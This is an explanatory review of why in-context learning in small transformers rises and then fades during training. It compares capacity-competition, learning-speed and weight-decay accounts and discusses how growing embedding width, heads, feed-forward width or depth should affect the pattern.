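# Varying model width and depth to test capacity-competition accounts of transient capabilities

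## What is a transient capability, and which parts of a network can be made larger?

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. These adjustments are meant to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers on the training data are from the right ones. A transient capability is an ability that the network gains and later loses, even though the training loss falls the whole time.

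The best-studied transient capability is in-context learning (ICL), solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. For example, a language model shown a few made-up words sorted into two invented groups can often sort the next word correctly. In-weights learning (IWL) instead means answering from input-label pairs that the network stored in its weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that when small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were trained, ICL appeared and was then replaced by IWL.

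Researchers still disagree about why in-context learning (ICL) is transient. Turnbull and Simon (2026) observe in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that most explanations posit two competing circuits, while others describe a shifting blend of two solutions. Their own account, which is for a different task, does not rely on circuits. If the two solutions do compete for limited capacity, the size of the network should affect how long ICL lasts, and size is easy to vary. But "size" covers several quantities that have different functions.

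### A task with two ways to be right

The experiments mostly use one task, which Singh and colleagues adapted from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). Its images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every character has a numerical label that stays the same throughout training. The network receives eight image-label pairs followed by a ninth image, the query, and has to give the query's label.

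In Singh and colleagues' version, three of the eight pairs always show the query's character. Three more show a second character, a distractor, so that the network can't succeed by naming the most frequent label. The remaining two show other characters. The network can either find the matching image among the pairs and copy its label (ICL) or recall the label that this character has always had (IWL). Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers need other sequences to tell them apart.

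In the examples below, letters stand for images of characters and numbers for labels. During training, character K always has label 41 and M always has 57.

| Sequence | Eight pairs | Query | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K 41, M 57, M 57, R 8, K 41, T 90, K 41, M 57 | K | 41 is right under either strategy, so it reveals nothing |
| ICL test | M 1, K 0, K 0, M 1, M 1, K 0, M 1, K 0 | K | 0 has to come from the context |
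| IWL test | M 57, R 8, T 90, C 112, F 305, G 76, H 640, J 19 | K | 41 has to come from the weights |
| Flipped labels | K 57, M 41, M 41, K 57, M 41, K 57, K 57, M 41 | K | 57 indicates ICL, 41 indicates stored pairs |

The ICL test replaces the familiar labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. Scoring compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so a network that ignores the context gets about 50%. Chan and colleagues normally ran this test on characters held out of training. Accuracy on trained characters was only slightly higher, which suggests that the test measures a general ability to match images.

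The IWL test is harder to interpret. Neither the query's character nor its label appears in the context, and with 1,600 characters a random guess is right once in 1,600 tries. In training, the right label was always in the context, so the test differs from anything the network has seen. Singh and colleagues' network answered 100% of training sequences correctly while its IWL score rose only very slowly. When they put the right label in the context beside a wrong image, scores began to rise sooner. A low IWL score is therefore weak evidence that the network has stored nothing. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later named the hybrid behind this pattern context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). In CIWL, the network uses stored character-label pairs to pick the answer from among the labels in the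 context.

Training uses 32 sequences per step, so 50 million steps amount to 1.6 billion sequences. There are around 10^27 possible sequences, so the network practically never sees the same one twice. It can still memorize which label goes with each character.

### Reading the curve

Singh and colleagues' default network has 12 layers, an embedding width of 64 and 8 attention heads per layer. They trained most networks for 50 million steps, stopped some earlier once ICL was clearly fading, and ran every configuration from two random starting points. Chan and colleagues had used the same depth and embedding width but trained for only 500,000 steps, a hundredth as many. With data that strongly favored ICL, they saw it rise and had no reason to expect it to fade.

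In the longer runs, accuracy on the ICL test climbs from 50% to a maximum, then slowly falls, while the score on the IWL test gradually rises and the loss keeps falling. The loss can keep falling even when the network already gets every training answer right, because it also depends on confidence. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% has a lower loss than one that gives it 99%.

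Three measurements describe such a curve. Peak height is the network's highest accuracy on the ICL test. Decay slope is how steeply accuracy falls after the peak. Crossover time is the training step at which the replacement solution, the strategy that takes over from ICL, begins to dominate the network's answers. The flipped-label test measures crossover time directly because the two strategies give different answers on it. Accuracy on this test counts the context's label as correct, and the crossover is the step where accuracy drops below 50%.

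These measurements don't always improve together. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of drawings per character from 10 to 20, the peak got higher and the slope got steeper. It is therefore incomplete to say that a change "helps" ICL without specifying the measurement.

Whether a decline appears also depends on the test. In shorter runs on images preprocessed by a fixed, pretrained encoder, networks trained on 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored copies) declined clearly on flipped labels while their standard ICL scores did not. Networks trained on 1,600 characters rose briefly on flipped labels but never reached 50%, so they have no crossover time in this sense. A plausible reason the two tests differ is that the standard test scores only the labels 0 and 1, which excludes the stored label. A network can therefore do well on the standard test after it has mostly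 stopped using the context in training.

The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues measures training by the number of sequences seen. In its small network, ICL and the replacement coexist from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, or roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps at 32 sequences per step. Even after this conversion, its crossover cannot be compared directly with one from a 12-layer network, because the small network has two layers and no feed-forward layers, is trained on two pairs per sequence instead of eight, and uses a different learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment).

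The basic pattern has been reproduced. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the image-label task for 40 million steps from four random starting points in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, and again found that ICL rose early and then gradually declined as IWL improved. Singh and colleagues also replaced the handwritten images with word representations from LLaMa language models. ICL sometimes failed to appear in that setting, but it faded in every case where it did appear.

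### The parts that can grow

A transformer turns each element of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers. The 17 tokens in this task are eight images, eight labels and the query. Each layer in turn reads the list for each token and adds its own values to the numbers in it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Embedding width is the length of the list, 64 by default.

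The residual stream does no computing, and what one layer writes to it stays there unless another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expect them to be in high demand because the layers contain far more computing units than the stream has dimensions. The networks of Kapl and colleagues, which follow the same default shape, have 256 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. Across twelve layers, that makes 3,072 hidden units that all read from and write to a stream of 64 numbers. If two solutions compete for capacity, the stream is an obvious place to look.

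An attention head moves information between tokens by comparing one token with the earlier ones, giving each a weight, and copying over a weighted mixture of their contents. ICL on this task needs at least two heads working in sequence. A head in one layer copies the identity of each image into the label token that follows it. In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, uses the query to find the label token that now carries the identity of a matching image, and copies that label to the output. This circuit therefore needs at least two layers. In the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a one-layer network learned the hybrid strategy and never acquired ICL.

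A transformer can be given more attention heads or wider ones, and both are tied to the embedding width. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, state the usual rule that embedding width equals the number of heads times the width of each head. With an embedding width of 64, for example, 8 heads have a width of 8 each. Doubling the embedding width could mean 16 heads of width 8 or 8 heads of width 16, and a report that gives only the embedding width doesn't specify which was used.

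Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, after attention has brought in information from elsewhere. In the notation of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), with x for the token's list of numbers, such a layer computes

φ(x W_K + b_K) W_V + b_V

The matrix W_K maps x to a longer list of numbers, one for each hidden unit. The function φ determines how active each unit is, and W_V converts these activities back to a list of the original length (b_K and b_V are constant offsets). Feed-forward width is the number of hidden units, usually four times the embedding width. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret each unit as one memory: its column of W_K detects a pattern, and its row of W_V holds what the layer adds when that pattern occurs. On this interpretation,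 feed-forward width is the number of memories in the layer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the division of labor between attention and feed-forward layers by training one-layer transformers on random binary sequences and switching to a fresh set halfway through. By the end, the networks had forgotten the first set. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch, and the hybrid recalled the first set at above-chance accuracy without further training. This is decent evidence that the feed-forward layers held the memories, though the accuracy was well short of full recall. Attention layers can store memories too. In the 2025 networks of Singh and colleagues, which had no feed-forward layers, the second-layer attention heads encoded which label went with which of 12,800 characters.

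In the same memory experiments, capacity grew about linearly with the total number of weights, at roughly half a bit to one bit per weight. A 12-layer network with embedding width 64 and feed-forward width 256 has about 590,000 weights in its layers, so at that rate it would hold some 300,000 to 590,000 bits. Labels for 1,600 characters need about 17,000 bits. This comparison is weak evidence, because the rate comes from quite different data and a real network also uses weights to match images and tell characters apart. Still, it suggests that the network does not run short of raw storage in the default setting. It could still run short of space in the stream, which is much smaller.

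Depth is the number of layers. Each extra layer adds attention heads and feed-forward units, so a deeper network has more room to store and compute. But it has to pass everything through a residual stream of the same width, which makes depth a poor substitute for embedding width in a test of crowding.

These ways of enlarging a network also add different numbers of weights, so "twice as large" can describe quite different networks. If the feed-forward width is four times the embedding width, doubling both roughly quadruples the weights in every layer, doubling the depth doubles the total, and doubling only the feed-forward width raises the total by about two thirds.

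An image encoder, a separate network that sits in front of the transformer and trains along with it, converts each drawing into the list of numbers that enters the residual stream. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers, then compressed it back to 64 before the first transformer layer. They call the quantity they varied an embedding dimension, but the residual stream stayed the same size. Singh and colleagues enlarged a different part of the network under a nearly identical name.

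These experiments all test how long ICL lasts when one part of the network grows and the data stay the same. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that wider embeddings made ICL peak higher and decline more gradually. Since widening the embedding normally enlarges the heads and feed-forward layers too, that result alone doesn't show which larger part made the difference.

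## What do capacity accounts predict when a network grows?

"Limited capacity" has two different meanings in explanations of why ICL fades, and they lead to opposite predictions about larger networks.

In the shared-space account, a network that holds two solutions at once has to pass the intermediate results of both through the same 64 numbers in the residual stream. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that ICL and the stored pairs interfere with each other there, and that ICL loses because training favors stored pairs in the long run. A wider embedding gives both solutions more space, so ICL should peak higher and fade more slowly.

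According to the limited-memorization account, a network would reach the lowest loss by storing every training pair, but a small network can't store them all and has to learn a general solution instead. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) sets out this view in order to test it. *Too Big to Think* (2025) defends it for arithmetic, where small models extrapolated rules and larger ones relied on memorized patterns. If the account is right, in-context learning lasts only while the network is too small to memorize the training data, and a larger network should lose it.

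Suppose the training data contain K pairs and the network can store at most C of them. If K is larger than C, ICL stays useful for the pairs that don't fit. If K is smaller, the network can eventually store everything. Growth changes the outcome only when it raises C above K. The default 12-layer network probably has far more storage than its 1,600 labels need, so on this account ICL should already fade there, and widening the embedding should not prevent that. Storage limits also can't explain why ICL appears at all in a network that has room to memorize, which requires a further claim about which solution the network learns faster.

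Both accounts must assume that the replacement solution ends up with a lower loss than ICL. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that ICL's loss stays higher because an attention head always leaves a little weight on tokens that don't match. An answer copied from the context is therefore never quite certain, a problem that stored pairs don't have.

The predictions depend on which part of the network grows:

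| Part made larger | Shared-space account | Limited-memorization account |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding width | ICL lasts longer | ICL is more likely to end, because the extra weights can store more pairs |
| Feed-forward width | No relief, because the stream stays the same size | ICL is more likely to end |
| Number of layers | No relief, and more layers write to the same stream | ICL is more likely to end |
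| Number of heads, at the same embedding width | No relief | Little change, because the heads get narrower and the number of weights stays the same |

The accounts differ most in what they predict about embedding width. The 2023 finding that wider embeddings went with a gentler decline fits the shared-space account, but it doesn't rule out a storage limit in other settings. On a different task, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that learning speed sets one boundary between memorizing and generalizing, and that limited capacity probably sets another.

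Chen and colleagues hold a version of the shared-space account in which mixing matters more than the amount of space. They attribute the conflict to transformers encoding the context and the query in one space, so they built a network that encodes the two separately and combines them only at the output. For the image-label task, the network stores one vector per character and replaces it with a vector computed from the context if the character appears there. With this separation alone, ICL accuracy ended at 55%, close to guessing, while IWL accuracy reached 99.6%. Both abilities lasted, at 91% and 89%, only when the researchers also added random noise to the outputs during training. So ICL can fade even when the two kinds of information have separate spaces, which is a problem for any account that relies on crowding alone.

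### The same second layer, a different first layer

In 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for the competition inside a network small enough to analyze part by part. They used the two-layer network described earlier, trained on 12,800 characters, with an embedding width of 64 and eight heads of width 8 in each layer.

The replacement solution was context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), not plain recall. The network used its stored image-label pairs to choose among the labels in the context, and could rarely produce the right label without seeing it there. At the end of training, it scored 98.7% on a test that put the right label in the context beside the wrong image, where guessing between the two labels gives 50%. When the right label was missing from the context, accuracy across all 12,800 labels reached only 0.08% in a run 16 times as long, compared with 0.008% for chance.

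ICL and CIWL are closely related. The flipped sequence from the previous section, cut to the two pairs that this network receives, is K 57, M 41, followed by K as the query. In training, K always had label 41 and M always had label 57.

| Step | ICL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads at label 57 | Attend to the image before it and copy in "K" | Attend to the label itself and add "M", its usual character |
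| First-layer heads at label 41 | Copy in "M" | Add "K" |
| Second-layer heads at the query K | Find the label marked "K", which is 57 | Find the label marked "K", which is 41 |
| Output | 57 | 41 |

The second-layer heads act as induction heads in both columns, but the character marked on each label comes from the neighboring image in ICL and from the label's own history in CIWL.

The attention patterns directly show the first-layer heads switching from the previous token to themselves. The researchers interpret these heads as adding a label's usual character, which they say is hard to verify. In an indirect test that supports this interpretation, they removed the first layer's influence on the second layer one channel at a time and repeated the CIWL test. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when they cut its influence on what the second-layer heads match against at the label tokens, and to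 59.3% when they cut its influence on what those heads copy. Cutting its influence on the query token lowered accuracy by only about three points. So the first layer matters for how the network represents the labels, but barely for how it represents the query.

CIWL's dependence on an earlier layer is odd, since a one-layer network can learn CIWL. It makes more sense if CIWL developed around a second layer that ICL was also using.

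### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints of a single training run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

One experiment replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint with those from the end of training, when CIWL dominated. Apart from an initial flat stretch, ICL rose, peaked and faded in these hybrids on the same schedule as in the original checkpoints. The second layer from the end of training could therefore still support ICL, even though the final network no longer used ICL.

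In the other experiment, they froze the embedding and first layer at a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later checkpoints. The network's behavior stopped changing at the point of the freeze. If ICL was strong at the frozen checkpoint, it stayed strong.

Together, these swaps locate the change in the first half of the network. They don't isolate the first-layer heads, because they also moved the embedding, which includes the numbers that represent each label. A change in how the network represents labels could therefore account for some of the effect, though the change in attention patterns makes the heads the likelier site.

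Sharing a layer also helps ICL form. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only ICL could work, the network stalled for a long time. With the final second layer from the normal run already in place, it learned ICL quickly. Second layers from a network trained only on sequences that CIWL could solve also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run. Layers taken earlier weren't ready, and those taken later had probably specialized too far.

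The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". One of their control experiments doesn't fit well with a simple crowding account. They stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, so ICL could never form, and CIWL developed at about its usual pace. If ICL had been taking up capacity that CIWL needed, CIWL should have developed sooner without it. Crowding, if there is any, seems to consist mostly of CIWL displacing ICL.

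These findings all come from networks without feed-forward layers. Adding those layers left the main result similar, but with only 5 drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and then came back. Singh and colleagues analyzed only the simpler network because its final state was easier to identify.

### Packing 12,800 pairs into eight heads

The second layer has only eight heads of width 8 to handle 12,800 character-label pairs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the pairs in superposition, meaning that many pairs use overlapping directions in the same few dimensions instead of each having its own.

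The evidence is indirect. Averaged over many sequences, all eight heads behave alike, but on a single sequence they can differ a lot. Each head puts only about 80% of its attention on the correct label. Sharpening any one head's attention improves its accuracy when the other heads are switched off, but often makes the whole network worse when they are all on. This suggests that the heads correct each other's errors, as they would if each held an imperfect part of a shared memory. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and the idea somewhat speculative.

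Theory gives a rough sense of how tightly the associations fit in this layer. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, proved that one attention layer with H heads of width h and embedding width d can store at least H × h + d associations. For this layer, that is 8 × 8 + 64 = 128, while CIWL needs 12,800. The 128 is a lower bound, and their trained networks stored considerably more. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, found that the total head width a layer needs to attend to the right targets grows roughly as the number of relations divided by the embedding width, times a logarithmic factor. Here 12,800 / 64 gives 200 before that factor, and the layer has a total head width of 64.

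Neither figure applies directly, because this task is easier than the ones in the theory. Adler's layer has to pick out the right targets in any context, however long, while this network only has to choose between two labels and may sometimes be wrong. The embedding also holds 64 numbers for every label, some 819,000 in all, and these could carry much of the information about which character a label belongs to. Still, both calculations make interference between stored pairs plausible. If interference limits CIWL, a larger network should improve CIWL, which replaces ICL, as well as ICL itself.

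### A toy loss for the competition

Singh and colleagues condensed their findings into a small mathematical model. It has four lists of numbers: a stands for the first-layer behavior that ICL needs, d for the first-layer behavior that CIWL needs, and b and c for the second-layer parts that both use. Primes mark the target values. The model learns by reducing this loss:

L = (‖a′⊗b′⊗c′ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d′⊗b′⊗c′ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

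The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, so each product is correct only if all its parts fit together. The first squared term is the ICL error and the second is the CIWL error. The loss multiplies these errors, so reducing either one to zero removes most of the loss. The constant μ₁ gives CIWL a long-run advantage, since perfect ICL still leaves μ₁ times the CIWL error. The last term, α‖a‖²‖d‖², represents the competition and is zero only when a or d is zero.

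In the simulations, a, b and c have 20 entries each, d has 160, and both μ₁ and α are 0.1. The longer list takes longer to learn, so ICL forms first. CIWL then catches up, and a shrinks back to zero. (In a few of the 12 random starts, neither mechanism got going.)

The formula shows why a disappears. Once CIWL is nearly perfect, its error is close to zero. That error multiplies any gain from keeping ICL accurate, so only the competition term still affects a. The term's gradient with respect to a is 2α‖d‖²a, which shrinks a at a rate proportional to α. Halving α makes the decline about half as steep. If α is zero, a does not shrink and ICL stays.

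ICL also stays if μ₁ is zero, because perfect ICL then leaves no loss for CIWL to reduce, and the competition term removes d instead. Singh and colleagues tested this in real transformers. ICL is normally at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the matching drawings in the context identical to the query. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network, and in a 12-layer network with feed-forward layers it showed no sign of declining. The networks were no larger than before, so ICL can last without more capacity, provided it fits the training data as well as the alternative does.

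The model has no term for network size, so predicting the effect of growth requires an assumption about how growth changes α. On the shared-space account, a wider embedding should lower α and make the decline gentler. But Singh and colleagues also suggest that α can be read as enforcing a rule that either a or d must be zero. If the network has to obey such a rule, extra space in the stream doesn't relax it.

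### Room for a role

One concrete reason to think such a rule exists is that an attention head's weights over the tokens it attends to always add up to one. A first-layer head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token has almost none left for the current token. It can split its attention between them, but then it does each job at partial strength. Widening the embedding lets a head compare and copy more detailed information, but the head still has only one set of weights per token.

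More heads, by contrast, mean more sets of weights, so some first-layer heads could keep copying the previous image while others attended to the label itself, and the second layer could draw on both. If ICL and CIWL compete for the roles of heads, the number of heads should matter more than the width of the stream. Roles do seem separable from particular heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in three pretrained language models, where some heads write each example's class into the label token after it and later heads match the query against those classes. The roles are the same in all three models, but different heads fill them.

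Even so, there is good reason to doubt that a shortage of heads explains the fading. The small network already had eight first-layer heads, and only three of them did the previous-token work that ICL relied on. Switching off those three when ICL was near its peak reduced ICL to chance. But when Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with the three heads disabled throughout, other heads took over, and ICL appeared slightly later and faded slightly more slowly. If heads were in short supply, a network with only five working first-layer heads should have lost ICL faster. This was a single run with a small effect, so it is weak evidence against the role explanation.

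Having enough heads for both strategies also creates no training pressure to keep both. On training data, ICL and CIWL give the same label for the query's character. Once CIWL is more reliable, training can improve the answer slightly by switching another head to CIWL, whether that head is original or added.

Extra heads may also help the replacement. Adler found that dividing a fixed total width among more heads reduces interference between stored relations, even when each token has only one target. Dana and colleagues found experimentally that storage grew in proportion to the number of heads when head width was fixed. Adding heads to both layers of the small network could therefore make room for ICL in the first layer while strengthening CIWL's memory in the second.

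The layer where roles conflict may also differ between tasks. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with feed-forward layers, on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The first attention layer attends to the previous state in both the general solution and the memorizing one that replaces it. The second layer changes from matching earlier occurrences of the current state to averaging over the whole sequence, so extra first-layer heads would not ease the conflict.

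One could test the role explanation on the image-label task by adding heads of the same width to the first layer only, while keeping the embedding at 64. Under the usual design rule, doubling the embedding while keeping head width at 8 also doubles the number of heads. If ICL then lasts longer, the result fits the shared-space account and the role explanation equally well.

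## What do accounts based on learning speed, weight norm and complexity predict?

Singh and colleagues' 2025 toy loss includes a competition term that drives out one of the two solutions. Nguyen and Reddy explained the same rise and fall of ICL with a model that has no such term. In their model, ICL and memorization occupy separate parts of the network, and each slows the other only by reducing the loss that both learn from.

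They simplified the image-label task to work out the training process on paper. Each of the K items in the training data is a random list of 63 numbers with a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each sequence has 100 labeled items, followed by a query that matches one of them. The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network with 512 hidden units per layer. One attention layer is enough for ICL here because each token contains both an item and its label, so no earlier head has to copy the item into the label's token.

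When K was far below 10,000, the network memorized the labels and never acquired ICL. When K was far above 10,000, it acquired ICL and did not memorize the labels. The change was abrupt. In much longer runs, ICL also faded, provided the attention weights were penalized more strongly than the feed-forward weights.

### Two scores added together

The reduced model describes the attention layer with two numbers. The sharpness s determines how much more attention the query pays to a matching item than to the others, and the strength w determines how much the copied label counts toward the answer. The feed-forward part ignores the context and turns the query x into a score φ(x), which is positive if it favors +1. The network's probability for the label +1 is

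σ(φ(x) + w·a)

where a is the attention-weighted average of the labels in the context and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a score into a probability. With n items in the context, the matching item gets a share e^s/(e^s + n − 1) of the attention. For n = 100, that share is 1% at s = 0 and 99.6% at s = 10.

Early in training s and w are both near zero, and they change as follows:

dw/dt = (c₁/n)·(e^s − c₂w)

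ds/dt = (c₁/n)·w·e^s

Here c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls toward zero as that part memorizes. c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends only on the feed-forward part. Since c₁ multiplies both equations, ICL develops at a speed proportional to c₁, so memorization slows it down. If c₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, ICL develops ten times more slowly.

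At first, the attention layer has almost no effect on how fast the feed-forward part memorizes, because the untrained attention layer changes the loss only by an amount of order 1/n. Once ICL forms, it removes most of the loss, and memorization slows down a lot.

These equations also give the time at which ICL forms. While w is small, the term c₂w hardly matters. Dropping it and dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/ds = 1/w, so w² = 2(s − s₀) if w starts at zero and s starts at s₀. Putting this into the second equation and integrating until s is very large shows that ICL forms at the time t for which

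I_K(t) = n·√(2π)·e^(−s₀), where I_K(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ c₁ dt′

If K is so large that the feed-forward part learns nothing, c₁ stays at 1/2, I_K(t) equals t, and ICL forms at t = n·√(2π)·e^(−s₀). For n = 100 and s₀ = 0, this is about 251 units of time, though the theory doesn't specify how many training steps make up one unit. Doubling the context length doubles the time. Raising s₀ by 0.5 cuts it by about 40%, so small differences between random starting points can greatly change when ICL forms.

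### Out of room or out of time

I_K(t) increases over time, but more slowly as the feed-forward part memorizes. In the example, ICL forms when I_K(t) reaches 251. The final value, I_K(∞), can be used to measure how long the feed-forward part needs to memorize K items, and ICL forms only if that value is high enough.

Nguyen and Reddy used this to distinguish capacity-limited networks from rate-limited ones. If the feed-forward part can't store all K items, the network is capacity-limited. Its c₁ levels off above zero, so the clock never stops and the network always acquires ICL eventually. With c₁ stuck at 0.05, for instance, the clock advances by 0.1 per unit of time and eventually reaches 251. If the feed-forward part can store everything, c₁ may fall so fast that the clock stops, which makes the network rate-limited. With c₁ = ½·e^(−t/100), for instance, the clock never gets past 100,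 and ICL never forms.

Continued growth in I_K doesn't prove that a network lacks capacity. If a few items are very common and most are very rare, the rare ones can stay unlearned for so long that I_K keeps growing even in a network with plenty of capacity.

To find out which kind of network they had, Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 items and tracked c₁. Each time, it fell fast enough for I_K(∞) to be finite. The switch from memorization to ICL happens at about 10,000 items, so the full network could have memorized all the items at that point, but it learned ICL first. This is fairly direct evidence against the limited-memorization account for this network, although no finite run can rule out that c₁ levels off at some tiny value.

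Memorization time is proportional to I_K(∞), which grew as about K^0.7, where K is the number of items. Doubling the number of items therefore makes memorization take about 1.6 times as long. The time to acquire ICL is proportional to the context length n. Setting the two times equal predicts that K*, the number of items at which the network switches to ICL, grows as n^(1/0.7), or about n^1.43. In the full transformer, trained with contexts of different lengths, the measured exponent was 1.41.

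This is the most convincing of their six checks because the 0.7 came from separate experiments without any attention layer. The others mostly compare the shapes of trends and distributions. The median time to acquire ICL grew linearly with context length across about 100 random starts per length, and also did so in a two-layer transformer. These times had a long-tailed distribution. Near K*, about 250 runs split into those that acquired ICL early and those that never did, with few in between.

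In another check, every context contained exactly 50 items of each label. This removes a small bias that normally pushes w upward, and as predicted, far more runs failed to acquire ICL. In runs where ICL faded, the losses on the two tests stayed close to the relation L_IWL ≈ −½·ln L_ICL, under which an ICL loss of 0.001 corresponds to an IWL loss of about 3.5. All six checks used a feed-forward width of 512, and the network's size differed only in the context-length check, which used a second layer.

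Gibson and colleagues tested the role of learning speed by changing it. Their network, which predicts the next state in sequences from K random processes, starts to generalize once K exceeds about 94. When they slowed the learning of the first-layer attention that the general solution needs, without changing what the network could compute, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the process that generated the sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. A storage limit can't explain the doubling, because slowing the attention's learning didn't change the network's storage.

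Above that threshold, the network generalizes first and memorizes later. The delay grew roughly as (7,000 − K)^(−2), so it should be four times as long at K = 4,000 as at K = 1,000, and above K = 7,000 the network should never memorize. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the threshold rose about exponentially with the length of the vector that carries the identity of the process to the second feed-forward layer.

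In the full network, that vector travels through the residual stream, so a wider stream should raise the threshold and shorten the delay. If the threshold rose from 7,000 to 14,000 and nothing else changed, the delay at K = 4,000 would shrink about 11-fold. The shared-space account predicts that widening the stream would have the opposite effect.

### Why ICL fades after it has formed

Once ICL has formed, nearly all of the query's attention goes to the matching item. If training also penalizes large values of w, the loss is approximately

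L = c₃·e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The factor c₃ is the average of e^(−φ), with φ counted as positive when the feed-forward part favors the right label. It starts near 1 and falls as that part memorizes. The first term pushes w up and the second pushes it down, and they balance when w·e^w = c₃/λ. The solution is

w = W(c₃/λ)

The Lambert function W is defined by this equation: W(y) is the number w for which w·e^w = y. For λ = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

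| c₃ | c₃/λ | w | Probability of the right label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 63.8% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.2% |

At w = 0.57, ICL is already close to useless because the feed-forward part gives confident but arbitrary scores to unseen items, and the copied label is too weak to override them. Nguyen and Reddy measured c₃ falling below 0.00001, which is low enough for ICL to disappear.

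The decline also speeds up, because the feed-forward part learns from the remaining loss, which contains the factor e^(−w). Relative to its speed without ICL, it memorizes roughly 1/190 as fast at w = 5.25 and more than half as fast at w = 0.57. ICL can therefore look stable for a long time before it disappears.

If λ is zero, no penalty pushes w down, so w keeps growing, more and more slowly, and ICL never fades. Similarly, ICL persists in the 2025 toy loss if the competition term is zero. In both models, memorization removes the benefit of ICL, but ICL disappears only because the penalty or the competition term also reduces it.

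Nguyen and Reddy confirmed the role of the penalty in their full network, where stronger weight decay (which shrinks weights slightly at every step) on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner. However, when Singh and colleagues added a weight penalty to their larger, 12-layer networks in 2023, ICL faded less, up to a point, and IWL seemed to become the transient ability. These results may be compatible, because a penalty on the whole network also penalizes memorization. But ICL had faded in those networks before the researchers added a penalty, and the formula doesn't explain that.

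### A timescale set by weight decay

In the norm-based account, the weight penalty decides which solution survives. Much of the theory behind it comes from work on grokking, where a network first memorizes its training data and finds the general solution only much later. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) and some earlier analyses of simpler models arrive at a transition time proportional to

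1/(learning rate × weight decay)

Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient) at every step. A weight that no longer helps reduce the loss therefore falls to about 37% of its value after 1/(learning rate × decay coefficient) steps. Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model used a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.001 on the attention part, so this takes 100,000 steps.

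ICL takes at least this long to fade, because w can't shrink faster than the penalty shrinks it. If memorization is even slower, w stays close to W(c₃/λ) and the speed of memorization determines how long fading takes.

The formula contains no term for network size, so at a fixed learning rate and weight decay, a larger network should switch at the same step as a smaller one. But *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also describes a proof for ridge regression, a linear model with a weight penalty, in which the bounds on the delay depend on the number of features as well. The number of features is a linear model's closest equivalent to width.

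Adding hidden units doesn't automatically lower a solution's weight penalty. If m units together produce an output y from an input of 1, each can use an input weight and an output weight of √(y/m). The squares of these weights sum to 2y for any m. This calculation covers only one input-output pair, though, and a wider network might still store thousands of pairs at once with a lower penalty.

The direction of the effect depends on which weights the penalty covers. If it covers all of them and the ICL circuit needs a smaller total weight norm than storing 1,600 labels does, ICL should survive, which would fit the 2023 result. If the penalty covers only the attention layer, ICL should fade.

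### How width enters the kinetic account

Nguyen and Reddy's model reduces the attention layer to two numbers, s and w, whatever the embedding width. The feed-forward part appears only through c₁, c₂ and c₃. Width can therefore affect the outcome only by changing how fast the feed-forward part memorizes.

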